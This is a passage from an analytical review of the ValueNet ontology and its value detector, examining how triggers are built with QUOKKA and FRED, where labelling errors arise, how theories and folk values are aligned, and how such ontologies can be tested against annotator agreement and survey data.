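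Further queries collect matching entries from other resources, such as BabelNet, which covers more than 270 languages. When a query returns the roles in a situation or general types of entity, many of the results have nothing to do with the value, so people also have to intervene. De Giorgis and Gangemi also advise checking the automatic steps manually.

Most of the growth happens in step 4, which relies on a simple rule. If a word sense evokes a frame, and the frame triggers a value, then the word sense triggers the value too:

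evokes(*w*, *f*) ∧ triggers(*f*, *v*) → triggers(*w*, *v*)

One decision about a frame can therefore add hundreds of triggers at once. This saves a lot of labour, but it also multiplies any mistake. Links in Framester have reliability scores from one to five, and De Giorgis keeps only those that score at least four. This filter addresses errors in Framester itself, but the person who selects the frames must still judge whether each one suits a value.

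Some of these selections are open to argument. De Giorgis linked Schwartz's value of power to the frame for prohibiting, reasoning that nobody can prohibit anything without some power, and to the frame for manipulating someone into doing something. He kept the frame for revenge under fairness because the starting dictionary lists "revenge" there and he considers an eye for an eye a twisted notion of fairness. These links are defensible as claims about how the ideas relate, but they are riskier as rules for reading text, since a complaint about a manipulative boss will count as a sign of valuing power, and a plea against revenge as a sign of valuing fairness.

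Step 6 has a different weakness. It starts from the bare word and doesn't use the frames selected in step 3, so the query runs on a word whose sense hasn't been chosen.

The procedure also gives some values far more triggers than others. Harm has 21 frames and 2,211 WordNet senses. Betrayal has 27 senses and liberty has 32, and De Giorgis found no suitable frame for either. The starting dictionary already had over six times as many entries for harm as for betrayal, but the finished graph has about eighty times as many WordNet senses for harm.

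The module for Schwartz's values is even more uneven. Power has 1,195 WordNet senses, while hedonism and stimulation have none. Their triggers come mainly from ConceptNet and Wiktionary, which De Giorgis does not list among the resources for the graphs his detector reads. If that list is complete, the detector could find stimulation only through a single DBpedia entry. Someone who used it to compare values in a newspaper archive might conclude that journalists care a lot about power and hardly at all about excitement, when the difference came from how many triggers each value has.

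### From a sentence to its values

To detect values in a sentence, a program must represent the sentence with the same kinds of entity as the trigger graph. FRED, a tool that combines statistical methods with hand-written rules, does this by turning an English sentence into a knowledge graph. It identifies the sense of each word, the frames the words evoke, the roles of the participants, and any people, places or ideas that have a DBpedia entry.

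De Giorgis shows FRED's output for the sentence "Italian politics risks being overwhelmed by the new wave of disgusting corruption". The main node is an event of risking whose agent is politics. Politics also undergoes an event of overwhelming, which is caused by a wave. FRED links "risks" to a VerbNet entry, and "politics", "wave" and "corruption" each to a WordNet sense.

Detection takes three steps:

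1. FRED turns the sentence into a graph.
2. The detector goes through the nodes and relations of this graph, keeps those that come from resources such as WordNet or FrameNet, and looks each one up in the trigger graph with a SPARQL query.
3. For each match, it adds a triple to the sentence's graph that connects the node to the value. If nothing matches, it labels the sentence "non-moral".

In the sentence about the protest against dictatorship, FRED takes "protest" in the first sense of the noun in WordNet, and "dictatorship" likewise. The lookup for "protest" then amounts to this query, in simplified notation:

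```
SELECT ?value
WHERE { protest-noun-1  triggers  ?value }
```

It returns subversion. The same query for "dictatorship-noun-1" returns oppression. The detector attaches both labels to the sentence's graph and stops.

These labels alone do not show what the protesters stand for. The "opposed to" links correctly lead from oppression to liberty, but they also lead from subversion to authority, and the protesters are not defending authority because they are planning the subversion themselves. To get both cases right, the program must also use the parts of the graph that show who is organising the protest and what it is directed against.

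Longer sentences produce more labels. De Giorgis works through "If governments act against democracy we must protest and even fight to defend freedom", which has fourteen words and receives six different ones:

- authority, from "governments";
- fairness, from "democracy";
- subversion, from "protest";
- harm, from "fight";
- care, from "defend";
- liberty, from "freedom".

Each label is understandable on its own. But the sentence is conditional, and nobody in it has fought or protested yet. A sentence reporting that all this happened yesterday would get the same labels.

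### Where the errors come from

One Reddit comment from De Giorgis and Gangemi contains a good sample of the errors. Its writer grants that the French politician Emmanuel Macron may be flawed or dishonest. But the writer thinks it far worse to steal his data and expose it in order to change the course of a national election, and also far more dangerous than voting for one flawed man. The detector assigned five labels:

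| Label | Trigger in the comment |
|---|---|
| betrayal | "expose", through the frame for revealing a secret |
| loyalty | "dishonest", through the frame for candidness; also "national" |
| learning | "course" |
| rigor | "act of dishonesty", through the frame for law |
| risk | "dangerous", through the frame for a risky situation |

Learning results from a parsing error. De Giorgis and Gangemi acknowledge that FRED, the parser, interpreted the "course" of an election as a course of study. The stored link from that sense of "course" to learning is sensible. Rigor looks like the result of a similar error, although they do not describe it as one. "Act of dishonesty" most likely evoked the frame for law because FRED interpreted "act" as a statute.

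FRED can also lose triggers. Asprino and colleagues report that it sometimes leaves out words in subordinate clauses, such as an adjective that describes a pronoun, because its rules treat them as less important. The fragmented syntax of tweets also causes trouble. When De Giorgis and Gangemi gave FRED 1,000 annotated Reddit sentences, it produced no graph for 56 of them. They suspect the causes were irregular grammar, very short sentences, slang and abbreviations such as "imho". A better parser would fix these faults without changing the value graph.

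FRED assigned the correct meaning to "dangerous", but the trigger graph wrongly linked the word to the value risk. That value is supposed to describe people who enjoy taking chances, but the writer of the comment is warning against a danger. The mistake goes back to step 3 of QUOKKA, where the builders accepted the frame for a risky situation. Of the five candidate frames, only RunRisk and Daring clearly describe a person who takes a risk. If the builders had kept only those two, "dangerous" would probably not have become a trigger for the value, at least by this route.

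"Dishonest" gets linked to loyalty because a frame covers opposite ways in which a situation can turn out. The frame for candidness concerns how open people are, so both "honest" and "dishonest" evoke it. Once a builder links the frame to loyalty, the rule in step 4 makes both words signs of loyalty. ConceptNet's confusion of fairness with prejudice has the same cause, since relatedness does not show whether a word supports or opposes a value. A builder could fix the problem with frames by linking words for honesty to loyalty one by one, but that would take the work that frames were meant to save.

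Asprino and colleagues discuss a tweet about anti-Islam bigotry after the Paris attacks, which points out that ISIS murders more Muslims than anyone else. Human annotators labelled it with cheating and harm. The detector found both, and added purity because "Muslim" is a trigger for it. (Cheating is an odd name for bigotry, but the starting dictionary puts "bigot" and "racism" under the vice of fairness. De Giorgis suggests that "not fairness" would describe this heading better.)

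They partly defend the purity label, on the grounds that their definition of purity includes the spiritual side of life and that human annotators apply a subjective threshold when deciding which values to record. This defence is too generous, because the tweet mentions Muslims as victims of murder and prejudice, and nothing in it concerns purity or the spiritual life. Linking the two confuses a group's beliefs with the content of a text about that group. In a large collection, every report of violence against Muslims would add to the count of purity, and a researcher might mistake the result for a finding about religion in public debate.

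Even with a perfect parser and sensible links, the detector would treat a word as a sign of its value regardless of what the sentence says about it. "He never betrayed his friends" would be labeled betrayal, because the detector looks up each node separately and ignores "never". "We are organizing a protest for dictatorship" would get the same two labels as the original if FRED chose the same word senses.

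Asprino and colleagues are aware of the problem and suggest that future versions could treat the denial of a violation as a commitment to the corresponding value, and do the same for verbs with a negative sense that take a trigger as their object. De Giorgis gives a related example, "The disgusting betrayal will be punished". Its only value word is "betrayal", but a reader infers from "disgusting" and "punished" that the speaker is committed to loyalty.

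A program that ignores negation may label "he never betrayed his friends" as betrayal. That label is acceptable to someone who only wants to know which moral topics a text touches on, since the sentence is about loyalty and its breach. Negation hardly matters if the program merges each value with its violation, but it matters a great deal if the program distinguishes them or makes claims about what the writer values. ValueCore separates recognising a value from committing to it, and a trigger alone is never evidence of commitment.

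Besides negation, a program would have to handle conditions, questions, sarcasm and quotations from people the writer disagrees with. FRED's graphs contain some of the structure this requires, such as who does what to whom, but the detector does not use it when assigning a label.

### What the trace adds to a label

The graph records which word produced each label and by what route. In the Macron comment, betrayal comes from the exposure of private data and loyalty comes partly from "national", which is reasonable in a comment about outsiders who interfere in an election. A conventional classifier might assign both labels without showing where they came from, so they could look contradictory. De Giorgis and Gangemi see this traceability as the main advantage of their method, because it shows that the two labels describe different parts of the text.

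The trace also shows that half of the support for loyalty comes from "dishonest", which does not support it. De Giorgis and Gangemi do not comment on this. A user who can see the trace, and not just a label, can discount "dishonest" and decide whether "national" alone is enough.

Because the trace is part of a graph, it can also show how the values in a sentence relate to each other. In "Police brutality is a threat to people's trust in institutions", De Giorgis finds harm in "police brutality", loyalty in "trust" and authority in "institutions". The graph connects them, so a program can recover that the harm threatens the loyalty and that the loyalty is towards an authority. The three labels alone would equally fit a sentence saying that trust in institutions prevents police brutality.

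Relations of this kind depend on an accurate parse. De Giorgis and Gangemi point out that Framester marks the agent of "steal" as socially reprehensible, which would let a program work out whom the Macron comment condemns. In the graph of the comment, however, the agent of "steal" is dishonesty, apparently because the commenter never names the thieves.

Traces also help with repairs. If a builder deletes the link from "Muslim" to purity, the error disappears from every text, and the effect on other labels is easy to predict. A neural classifier usually has no single item to delete. But a trace is only reliable for the version of the graph that produced it. The Macron comment received the label betrayal through a frame, whereas De Giorgis's thesis, from the same year, counts no frames among the triggers of betrayal. The two accounts presumably describe different versions of the module, so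 repeating the analysis today may give a different answer.

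## Can one graph hold several theories and everyday values?

People also use the word "value" for things like punctuality, fitness and wealth, which neither Schwartz nor the moral foundations theorists list under those names. De Giorgis and Gangemi think the two theories miss such values because both look for categories that hold in every culture. One of their examples is whether a healthy life should move someone up the waiting list for an organ transplant. People disagree about this, and the disagreement seems to be about values. De Giorgis and Gangemi also object that Schwartz fixed the number and arrangement of his values before collecting the evidence, although researchers have since tested the theory in 82 countries.

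Both theories have a partial answer to this objection. Moral foundations theory treats the general idea as universal and lets its cases vary by culture. Every culture has a notion of degradation, for example, but cultures differ over which acts are degrading. De Giorgis points out that people who regard the body as a temple may look down on those with unhealthy habits, which would make fitness a local case of sanctity. Schwartz's 19 values also cover more everyday values than the objection suggests, though under different names. Wealth comes under power through resources, staying healthy comes under personal security, and punctuality fits dependability reasonably well.

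Filial piety, the duty children owe their parents, is a better example for the critics. The scoping review *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures* found 13 articles that measured it, compared with 34 for Schwartz's values and 10 for the moral foundations. A modeller could put filial piety under tradition, caring or authority, but each choice would leave out part of it.

### A third theory in its own module

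The ValueNet ontology does not choose between theories, and each module has its own identifiers. Besides the two modules already described, there is one for Oliver Scott Curry's theory, in which morality is a set of solutions to problems of cooperation. It has seven moral elements:

| Moral element | Strategy | Basic idea | Breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| family values | kinship | give relatives special care | neglect |
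| group loyalty | mutualism | work together rather than alone | betrayal |
| reciprocity | exchange | return favours and injuries | cheating |
| heroism | hawk | show strength in public | cowardice |
| deference | dove | submit to superiors | disrespect |
| fairness | division | share disputed goods equally | unfairness |
| property rights | possession | respect whoever had it first | theft |

The table shows why the theories need separate identifiers. Cheating is the breach of fairness in moral foundations theory but the breach of reciprocity in Curry's theory, where fairness has a breach of its own. If a builder merged the two entries called "cheating", a query for its opposite would return both fairness and reciprocity, though neither theory pairs cheating with both.

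De Giorgis defines the elements, breaches and strategies in terms of one another. With the names shortened, the axioms for fairness are:

```
Fairness   EquivalentTo: strategy some Division
Fairness   EquivalentTo: negativeCounterpart some Unfairness
Unfairness EquivalentTo: positiveCounterpart some Fairness
Division   EquivalentTo: generates some Fairness
```

If someone records that an equal split of an inheritance uses a strategy of division, the reasoner derives that the split is a case of fairness and that it has some unfairness as its counterpart. But no axiom describes what dividing something involves, so a person has to enter the fact that the split uses this strategy.

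Curry calls a combination of elements a moral molecule. Fraternity, for instance, combines family values with group loyalty. De Giorgis generated a class for every possible combination and reports 16,637 classes. The seven elements and seven breaches allow only 2¹⁴ − 14 − 1 = 16,369 combinations of two or more, and it is unclear where the other 268 come from.

More seriously, a combination does not record how its elements are related. De Giorgis imagines two relatives who lead rival clans and drag them into a fight. This case involves family and group loyalty, as fraternity does, so it would probably belong to the same class. To separate the two, a modeller would need rules about who is related to whom and who leads which group. The module also has no triggers, because Curry's elements are patterns of interaction, which existing frames do not capture well. A program can therefore query the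 theory but can't yet use it to label a text.

### Everyday values from the web

For everyday values, De Giorgis and Gangemi built a module called FOLK. They proceeded in five steps:

1. They collected more than 350 candidates, mainly from seven web pages that list "core", "personal", "inner" or "cultural" values, and recorded which page each one came from.
2. They went through the list by hand, merged duplicates such as "winning" and "victory", and arranged the rest in a taxonomy.
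3. They modelled each value as a frame.
4. They aligned the values with Schwartz's theory and moral foundations theory where they could.
5. They filled in the triggers with the QUOKKA procedure.

The result includes punctuality, frugality, authenticity, intelligence and wealth. It has more than 300 values according to the paper, but "more than 200" according to De Giorgis's thesis from the same year. Perhaps the two versions differ in how many near-duplicates were merged. The number depends on decisions like the one about winning and victory, which can be hard to make consistently. For example, brilliance and cleverness stayed separate because brilliance is more momentary, but the module does not yet represent that difference.

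The entries in a long list of values may overlap, and the theories may already cover some of them. One of Schwartz's questionnaire items for self-direction describes a curious person who tries to understand everything, although De Giorgis and Gangemi say the main theories completely ignore learning as a value. His item for stimulation describes someone who looks for adventures and likes to take risks, which is very close to the folk value of risk.

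Psychologists test whether two values are distinct by checking that people's answers about them are not too highly correlated. Even in Schwartz's list of ten values, earlier analyses found three pairs so highly correlated that Davidov and others proposed merging them, as Beierlein, Davidov and colleagues recount in *Testing the discriminant validity of Schwartz' portrait value questionnaire items*. De Giorgis and Gangemi report no such test for the folk values, and it would be surprising if 300 of them passed. *Moral Foundations Theory*, a chapter by the theory's developers, also proposes explicit criteria for admitting a foundation and says that the list is expected to change. FOLK required only that a value appear on a web page and be kept during editing.

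The web pages also reflect a particular culture. The value names are English, and some of the sources are life coaches' guides to living better. Such pages probably favour traits that help people to improve themselves or get on at work, so they are an odd place to look for what supposedly universal theories miss in other cultures. De Giorgis concedes that the module has no expert authority and says it is meant to add a popular perspective to the theories. That is a reasonable aim, but the perspective is that of people who write lists of values for the web, and most people may not talk about their friends in this way.

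A builder could ask people directly instead. Levine, in *an alternative to Moral Foundations Theory*, sorted the moral ideas of 18 participants under 30 headings. Some resemble moral foundations, but others concern how to form a moral opinion, such as deliberation, balance and scepticism about human reasoning. The participants also proposed 1,283 links themselves, though 18 people are far too few to represent a culture. De Giorgis and Gangemi leave the relations among folk values, apart from the taxonomy, to future work. Later projects collect values from conversations with people or with language models, which avoids the self-help pages but introduces other biases.

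### What a link between theories asserts

It is easy to put several theories in one graph when their modules share only a very general class, because the modules can then hardly contradict one another. But a program also cannot infer anything about Schwartz's values from a moral foundation without alignments, which are links between the categories of different theories. De Giorgis and Gangemi do not specify which kind of link connects the folk values to the two theories, although different kinds allow different conclusions.

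Take Schwartz's tradition and the authority foundation. Tradition is respect for the customs and ideas of one's culture or religion. Authority concerns leadership and deference within a hierarchy, but De Giorgis also includes respect for tradition in his description of it. The two clearly overlap, but two cases show that they can come apart:

- Villagers hold their yearly festival although the government has banned it. They act from tradition and defy authority.
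- Office workers obey a new manager who abolishes an old custom. They respect authority and give up a tradition.

If a builder enters the first as a case of tradition and the second as a case of authority, the reasoner will make these mistakes:

| Link | Festival | Office |
|---|---|---|
| tradition is equivalent to authority | counts as respect for authority | counts as tradition |
| tradition is a subclass of authority | counts as respect for authority | no mistake |
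| authority is a subclass of tradition | no mistake | counts as tradition |
| tradition is a close match for authority | no mistake | no mistake |

Because tradition belongs to conservation, the first and third links would also make every case of authority inherit only a self-protective attitude. That restriction is not part of moral foundations theory.

Inherited axioms can make a plausible alignment produce wrong inferences. Schwartz's self-direction is about freedom, so a builder might make the liberty foundation a subclass of it. In the museum example, the liberty of Italy would then be a case of self-direction, and the reasoner would infer that it has a personal focus and no social one, although a nation's liberty is plainly a social concern. The subclass link would also put one of the proud visitor's reasons in openness to change, opposite the conservation group that contains his patriotism.

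Close match avoids these mistakes because it implies so little. The relation comes from SKOS, a web standard for linking vocabularies, and means that two concepts are similar enough to be interchangeable in some searches. A reasoner derives the same link in the other direction from a close match, but nothing about particular cases. However, a program that uses the link can still make the mistakes. QUOKKA treats a close match with a selected frame as enough to add a trigger, and De Giorgis gives this as one reason why power has so many WordNet senses. If a detector treated the close match between tradition and authority in the same way, it would label the festival with authority.

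Folk values can also connect two theories by accident. If one builder declares a folk value called "respect" equivalent to tradition, and another declares it equivalent to authority, the reasoner will infer that tradition and authority are equivalent, although neither builder said so. Close matches avoid this because the reasoner does not chain them.

### What the correlations support

The psychologist Gilad Feldman compared the two theories by combining five cross-cultural samples, 32,492 people in total, who had answered questionnaires for both. People who put conservation above openness to change tended to care more about the "binding" foundations of loyalty, authority and sanctity. Those who put self-transcendence above self-enhancement tended to care more about the "individualizing" foundations of care and fairness. Each theory also predicted differences in moral attitudes and behaviour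 that the other did not, which is good evidence against treating their categories as equivalent.

*Basic value orientations and moral foundations* (Zapko-Willmes, Schwartz and colleagues, 2021) analysed self-ratings and ratings by people who knew them for 924 participants, as well as self-ratings from 555 pairs of twins. Conservation and the binding foundations partly converged. They shared much of their genetic influence, but each also had genetic factors of its own. Self-transcendence and the individualizing foundations were genetically linked but diverged in structure, although the researchers had expected them to converge. The evidence for a close match is therefore stronger for conservation and the binding foundations than for Schwartz's "caring" and the care foundation, even though those two have nearly the same name.

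Making every foundation a subclass of some Schwartz value would also be a mistake. Graham, Nosek and colleagues (2011) argue in *Mapping the Moral Domain* that the moral domain is not just a subset of what value questionnaires measure. They had an interest in saying this because they were introducing their own questionnaire, but Feldman's results are consistent with their claim.

Part of the correlation between tradition and authority may come from the wording of the questions. *Moral foundations theory and the narrative self* includes an item for the authority foundation that asks whether someone conformed to the traditions of society. Anyone who values tradition is likely to score higher on authority because of that item alone. Another item, given in *Latent Profile Analysis of Moral Foundations*, asks whether all children need to learn respect for authority but does not mention tradition.

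More fundamentally, a correlation can't justify a subclass link by itself. It shows that people who hold one value tend to hold another, whereas a subclass link means that every case of one value is also a case of the other. Even if everyone who loved tradition also respected authority, holding the banned festival would still be an act of defiance.

The correlations also come in degrees. Feldman found that they rise and fall in a wave around Schwartz's circle. If *θ* is a value's position on the circle, the correlation *r* between that value and a foundation is roughly:

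*r*(*θ*) = *a* + *b* cos(*θ* − *θ*₀)

Here *θ*₀ is the position where the correlation peaks, *b* is the height of the wave and *a* is its average level. A foundation is therefore related to all of Schwartz's values, strongly to some and weakly or negatively to others. A builder who links authority only to tradition leaves out every other point on this curve.

The correlations may also differ between societies. Victoria University of Wellington's *How and When Do Personal Values Guide Our Attitudes and Sociality?* describes a meta-analysis in which the context people lived in affected how their values were linked to their social attitudes, including attitudes representing the moral foundations. According to *Why Are General Moral Values Poor Predictors of Concrete Moral Behavior*, some studies could not reproduce the five separate foundations, especially outside Western, educated, industrialised,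 rich and democratic societies. An alignment that looks right in one country might therefore be wrong in another, and an OWL axiom has no place to record where the alignment holds.

A modeller could instead treat the alignment as an entity, as ValueCore does with judgments, and attach the correlation, the sample and the source to it. De Giorgis's Exuviae module does part of this. It records that a concept generalises, specifies, reframes or contradicts the one it derives from, with a reference and an explanation in ordinary language. These relations are meant for concepts that derive from others, so they would not quite suit tradition and authority, which come from different lines of research. The reference and explanation would still let a later user check why somebody linked the two.

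### Living with rival theories

Suppose someone steals medicine for a sick brother. In Curry's scheme, the act would combine the elements of family values and theft. In moral foundations theory, it involves care and perhaps cheating. In Schwartz's terms, it expresses caring at the expense of conformity to rules. A graph can store all three descriptions, but it doesn't determine which one a program should use.

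Exuviae has classes for a selection criterion and its result, so a user can record why one theory was preferred. De Giorgis suggests criteria such as better grounding in the literature or a structure that is easier to put into practice. The user still has to choose the criterion, and ease of use is a questionable one. It would count against Curry's theory because nobody has built triggers for it, which has no bearing on whether the theory is right. A program that runs every module with triggers would leave out Curry's theory for the same reason. FOLK has hundreds of values, so it is likely to produce many labels, and a reader may mistake their number for importance.

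Still, separate modules are much better than one merged list. De Giorgis and Gangemi attach the address of the source page to each folk value, so a user can trace a surprising label with a query like this, in simplified notation:

```
SELECT ?value ?source
WHERE { dangerous-adjective-1  triggers         ?value .
        ?value                 wasAttributedTo  ?source }
```

The query returns the value "risk" and the web page it came from. Someone who wants only values backed by psychological research can then exclude FOLK and rerun the analysis.

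The source address identifies only the page where the builders found the value's name. It does not record how many people hold the value, where those people live, or why the builders merged the name with another or aligned it with a particular theory. Users are most likely to dispute the decisions about merging and alignment.

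## How is a value ontology tested?

A user who disputes one of the builders' decisions needs a way to check it. A value ontology can be tested in several ways, and a good result means something different in each.

| Test | What the tester does | What a good result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Logical consistency | runs a reasoner on the axioms and some sample data | the axioms do not contradict one another |
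| Competency questions | queries the ontology with questions its designers chose | it contains the information they wanted in it |
| Worked scenario | describes one case with the ontology's classes and collects the inferences | the parts work together on that case |
| Coverage | counts how many texts in a collection receive a value | the triggers occur in ordinary language |
| Agreement with human labels | compares the program's labels with people's | the labels match what those people saw in the texts |
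| Fidelity to the theory | compares the ontology with the psychological theory and its survey data | the translation into axioms kept the theory's structure |
| Usefulness | runs a task with and without the ontology | the ontology helps with that task |

Consistency checks, competency questions and scenarios are easy to run because the builders need only their own files. A consistency check can expose a serious fault, such as the derivation that gives patriotism an attitude both self-protective and free of anxiety. But it finds only contradictions, so an ontology that listed cruelty as a kind of care would pass unless an axiom ruled this out.

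### Competency questions

A competency question is one that the designers require the ontology to be able to answer. De Giorgis and colleagues list five for the Schwartz module, here in plain words:

1. Is a given thing a case of some value in Schwartz's theory?
2. Which values have a social focus, and which a personal one?
3. What is the opposing focus of a given value?
4. What is the attitude of a given value?
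5. What is the opposing motivation of a given value?

They list four for moral foundations theory, the last two of which also need the triggers:

1. Is a given thing a case of some value in moral foundations theory?
2. What value is opposed to a given thing?
3. Is there a value in a given sentence?
4. Which set of values does a given word or sentence activate?

There are similar questions for the folk module. De Giorgis and Gangemi also want it to show how a trigger relates to the rest of its sentence, and what stance the sentence expresses towards the things it mentions.

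De Giorgis and colleagues evaluate the two theory modules mainly with the scenario of the two museum visitors. They go through the inferences about Pietro Micca and note which question each one answers. Every question gets an answer, but the same people wrote the questions, the classes, the stored links and the scenario. They also do not say what would count as a wrong answer. If a builder had mistakenly recorded fairness as the opposite of care, a query for the opposite of care would return fairness, and the question would still count as answered.

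Successful answers to these questions therefore show that queries can retrieve what the authors put into the ontology, but not that the content is true or that it helps any program. The questions are still worth writing because a query that returns nothing reveals a missing class or link, but they can't reveal an omission that nobody thought to ask about. For example, none of the five Schwartz questions is about which values are compatible, and the module has no relation for compatibility.

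A stricter test would be easy to run. A psychologist who knows Schwartz's theory but has not seen the ontology could write down the attitude, focus and opposites of all 19 values. The builders would then compare the query results with this list. The purely social focus that the module gives universalism would probably be a mismatch.

### The coverage test of the folk values

De Giorgis and Gangemi tested their folk values on the Reddit comments that Trager, Ziabari and colleagues (2022) describe in *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus*. The collection contains 16,123 comments, and at least three trained annotators labelled each one with the moral foundations they saw in it. Annotators could also choose "non-moral", or "thin morality" for a moral judgment that does not clearly refer to any foundation.

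The test covers the first 1,000 annotation entries. An entry is one annotator's labels for one text, so the same text appears several times. FRED, the parser, produced a graph for 944 entries, which contain only 306 distinct sentences. In the original annotation, 228 of the 944 entries had at least one moral foundation, 153 had thin morality and 563 were non-moral. The detector found at least one folk value in 855 entries, including 635 of the 716 that annotators had called non-moral or only thinly moral. By subtraction, the other 220 had a moral foundation:

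| Annotator's label | Entries | Given a folk value | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least one moral foundation | 228 | 220 | 96% |
| thin morality or non-moral | 716 | 635 | 89% |
| all | 944 | 855 | 91% |

De Giorgis and Gangemi conclude that the module reveals much latent moral content that the annotators' categories could not express. They consider the thin-morality entries the most meaningful to examine, because in these entries an annotator sensed something moral but found no foundation that fit.

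The alternative explanation is that the detector assigns values too freely. Thin morality can explain only a small part of the result. Even if the detector found a folk value in all 153 thin-morality entries, it found one in at least 482 (86%) of the 563 entries that annotators had called non-moral. The detector also hardly distinguishes the two groups in the table. A random entry has a 24% chance of carrying a moral foundation, compared with 26% for an entry in which the detector found a folk value.

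A folk value need not be moral. "She always turns up on time" expresses punctuality, and an annotator would be right to call it non-moral, so the overlap with non-moral entries doesn't prove De Giorgis and Gangemi wrong. But coverage isn't evidence of success either, because a program that labelled every sentence with "risk" would score 944 out of 944. With more than 300 values, each with its own triggers, a reasonably long sentence is likely to match at least one.

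The comment about Emmanuel Macron's stolen data, which they chose as an illustration, doesn't support their case because all three of its folk labels (learning, rigor and risk) look like mistakes. Two annotators had called the comment thinly moral and one had called it non-moral, so it adds at least three to the 635.

What would decide between the two explanations is precision, the share of assigned labels that are right. A tester could proceed as follows:

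1. Draw a random sample of distinct sentences that annotators called non-moral, and take one detected folk value from each.
2. Show each sentence to several people with the value and its definition, and ask whether the sentence expresses or calls up that value.
3. Mix in decoys, which are folk values picked at random that the detector did not assign to the sentence.
4. Compare how often people accept the detected values and the decoys.

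The decoys matter because people can persuade themselves that almost any sentence expresses almost any value. If people accepted 70% of the detected values and 10% of the decoys, De Giorgis and Gangemi would be largely right about latent content. If people accepted 30% of the detected values and 25% of the decoys, the detector would be little better than chance. A sample of 250 sentences would be enough to estimate its precision to within about six percentage points.

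De Giorgis and Gangemi tabulate an agreement count for each annotator but don't explain what counts as agreement, so the count can't be used as a measure of precision. They correctly point out that no baseline exists for folk values and that the task is subjective, which is a reason to ask several people about each label.

### How far people agree

Confidence varied widely even among the trained annotators. Across the 944 entries, they marked themselves "not confident" 106 times, and 94 of those came from one person, who labelled 157 entries. Another annotator labelled 163 entries and never chose "not confident".

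Researchers usually report agreement between annotators with a statistic that subtracts the agreement expected by chance. In Cohen's kappa, for two annotators, *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the chance agreement:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Fleiss's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha extend the idea to more than two annotators.

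In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026), twelve annotators read short Russian texts and chose the most prominent of Schwartz's ten values in each, with two people judging each of 1,000 texts. The two chose the same value 62.4% of the time. With ten labels in roughly equal use, chance agreement is about 10%, so kappa is (0.624 − 0.10) / 0.90, or 0.58. At least one of the two supported the reference label, which two language models had jointly selected, for 95% of the texts, and both did for 61%, so the same judgments can look much better or about the same depending on the measure.

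That is a favourable case, because each text had to receive exactly one value. Agreement is low for ordinary social media posts. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) had 1,079 Americans rate 5,211 posts for Schwartz's 19 values, with a median of six raters per post. An off-the-shelf language model agreed with the raters even less than they agreed with one another. In one post, the writer pointed out that not every disability is visible. The raters all saw concern for other people in it and none saw tradition, but they were split over humility.

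*Whose Values?* and *Taking a SEAT* (2025) report similar results. *Taking a SEAT* found high agreement about the topic of a text but relatively low agreement about its values, so people may understand what a text is about and still disagree about which values it expresses.

*The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments* (Mirzakhmedova, Kiesel and colleagues, 2023) describes the main collection of arguments labelled with Schwartz-based values. It contains 9,324 arguments, each labelled by three crowdworkers for 54 values. About half came from an earlier set of 5,270, which included 100 arguments from the Chinese website Zhihu. According to *Will Annotators Disagree?* (2025), everyone who labelled that earlier set had a Western background, so even perfect agreement among them would not show that Chinese readers see the same values in the arguments.

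The two main collections of text labelled for moral foundations come from Twitter and Reddit. In *Learning Moral Diversity*, Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026) calculated Krippendorff's alpha for the 23 annotators of 35,108 tweets. Agreement was low to moderate, and clearly lower for authority, loyalty and purity than for care and fairness. Trager and colleagues report that most kappas for the Reddit comments are also low, but rise to medium or high when adjusted for how rarely each foundation occurs.

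Rare labels make ordinary kappa hard to interpret, but a high adjusted score may only mean that annotators agree about where purity is absent. By majority vote, only 323 of the 16,123 Reddit comments (2%) involve purity. If two annotators each marked 20 comments out of 1,000 for purity and never picked the same one, they would still agree on the 960 that neither marked. Ordinary kappa would correctly be slightly below zero, but the adjusted score would be 0.92. For a yes-or-no label, that score is 2*p*ₒ − 1, where *p*ₒ is the share of comments on which the annotators agree.

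### What disagreement does to a score

Bulla, De Giorgis and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models meet moral values*, measured how well a person does at the task usually set for programs. They took each Reddit annotator in turn, treated that person's labels as predictions, and scored them against the majority of the others. The score was F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, where recall is the share of the right labels that the predictor finds. These are the averages for comments about everyday life, weighted by how much each annotator contributed:

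| What the annotator had to identify | F1 |
|---|---|
| care | 0.73 |
| fairness | 0.53 |
| loyalty | 0.35 |
| purity | 0.29 |
| authority | 0.21 |
| all five foundations | 0.59 |
| whether the comment is moral at all | 0.84 |

These figures probably overstate how well the annotators did. Bulla and colleagues removed labels the annotator was unsure about, and left out the comments on French politics because agreement on them was too low. The Macron comment was almost certainly among them. The figure for authority is also uncertain, since the majority found authority in only 141 of the 4,813 everyday comments.

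A detector's score is hard to interpret without such a benchmark. An F1 of 0.25 for authority would match a typical trained person, but a higher score of 0.55 for care would fall well short of one. A program can also beat the average annotator without any special moral insight. The majority label is a kind of average, and a program that predicts typical answers may come closer to it than any individual with opinions of their own.

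Ren and colleagues have good evidence that annotators disagree for reasons beyond carelessness, so adding more annotators may not solve the problem. They trained one classifier on the text of the tweets alone and another on the text and the identity of the annotator who assigned each label, then tested how well each predicted individual annotators' labels. Including the annotator's identity raised the average F1 from 62.6 to 72.8 on a scale of 100. The gain was largest for purity and authority, two of the foundations with the lowest agreement. Some of the gain reflects simple habits, such as one person using a label more freely than another. But a version that could learn only those habits reached 66.8, so the rest of the gain came from other differences between annotators.

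Epstein and colleagues found something similar for Schwartz's values. After their model learned from a small number of a person's ratings, its rank correlation with that person's ratings was 66% higher than other people's.

Scoring a detector against majority labels counts a consistent minority view as error. For a graph-based detector, it would be more informative to report agreement with each annotator separately, along with the links that produced the disputed labels. If some annotators agree with the link from "police" to security and others don't, averaging their labels hides the fact that the link reflects only some annotators' views.

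Testers also have to check what question the annotators were answering. *Investigating Human Values in Online Communities* (2024) tells annotators to count a sentence as expressing a value even when the sentence violates that value, and asks separately whether it supports or violates the value. A detector could therefore do well on the labels for expression and badly on the labels for support or violation, especially if it ignores negation.

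### Comparing the graph with surveys

Researchers can test an ontology's links between texts and values against human labels, and the relations among values against questionnaire data. If the ontology preserves the structure of Schwartz's circle, values that are close in the graph should correlate more strongly in surveys than values that are far apart.

The test takes four steps:

1. For each pair of values *i* and *j*, calculate a distance *d*ᵢⱼ in the graph. Nineteen values give 171 pairs.
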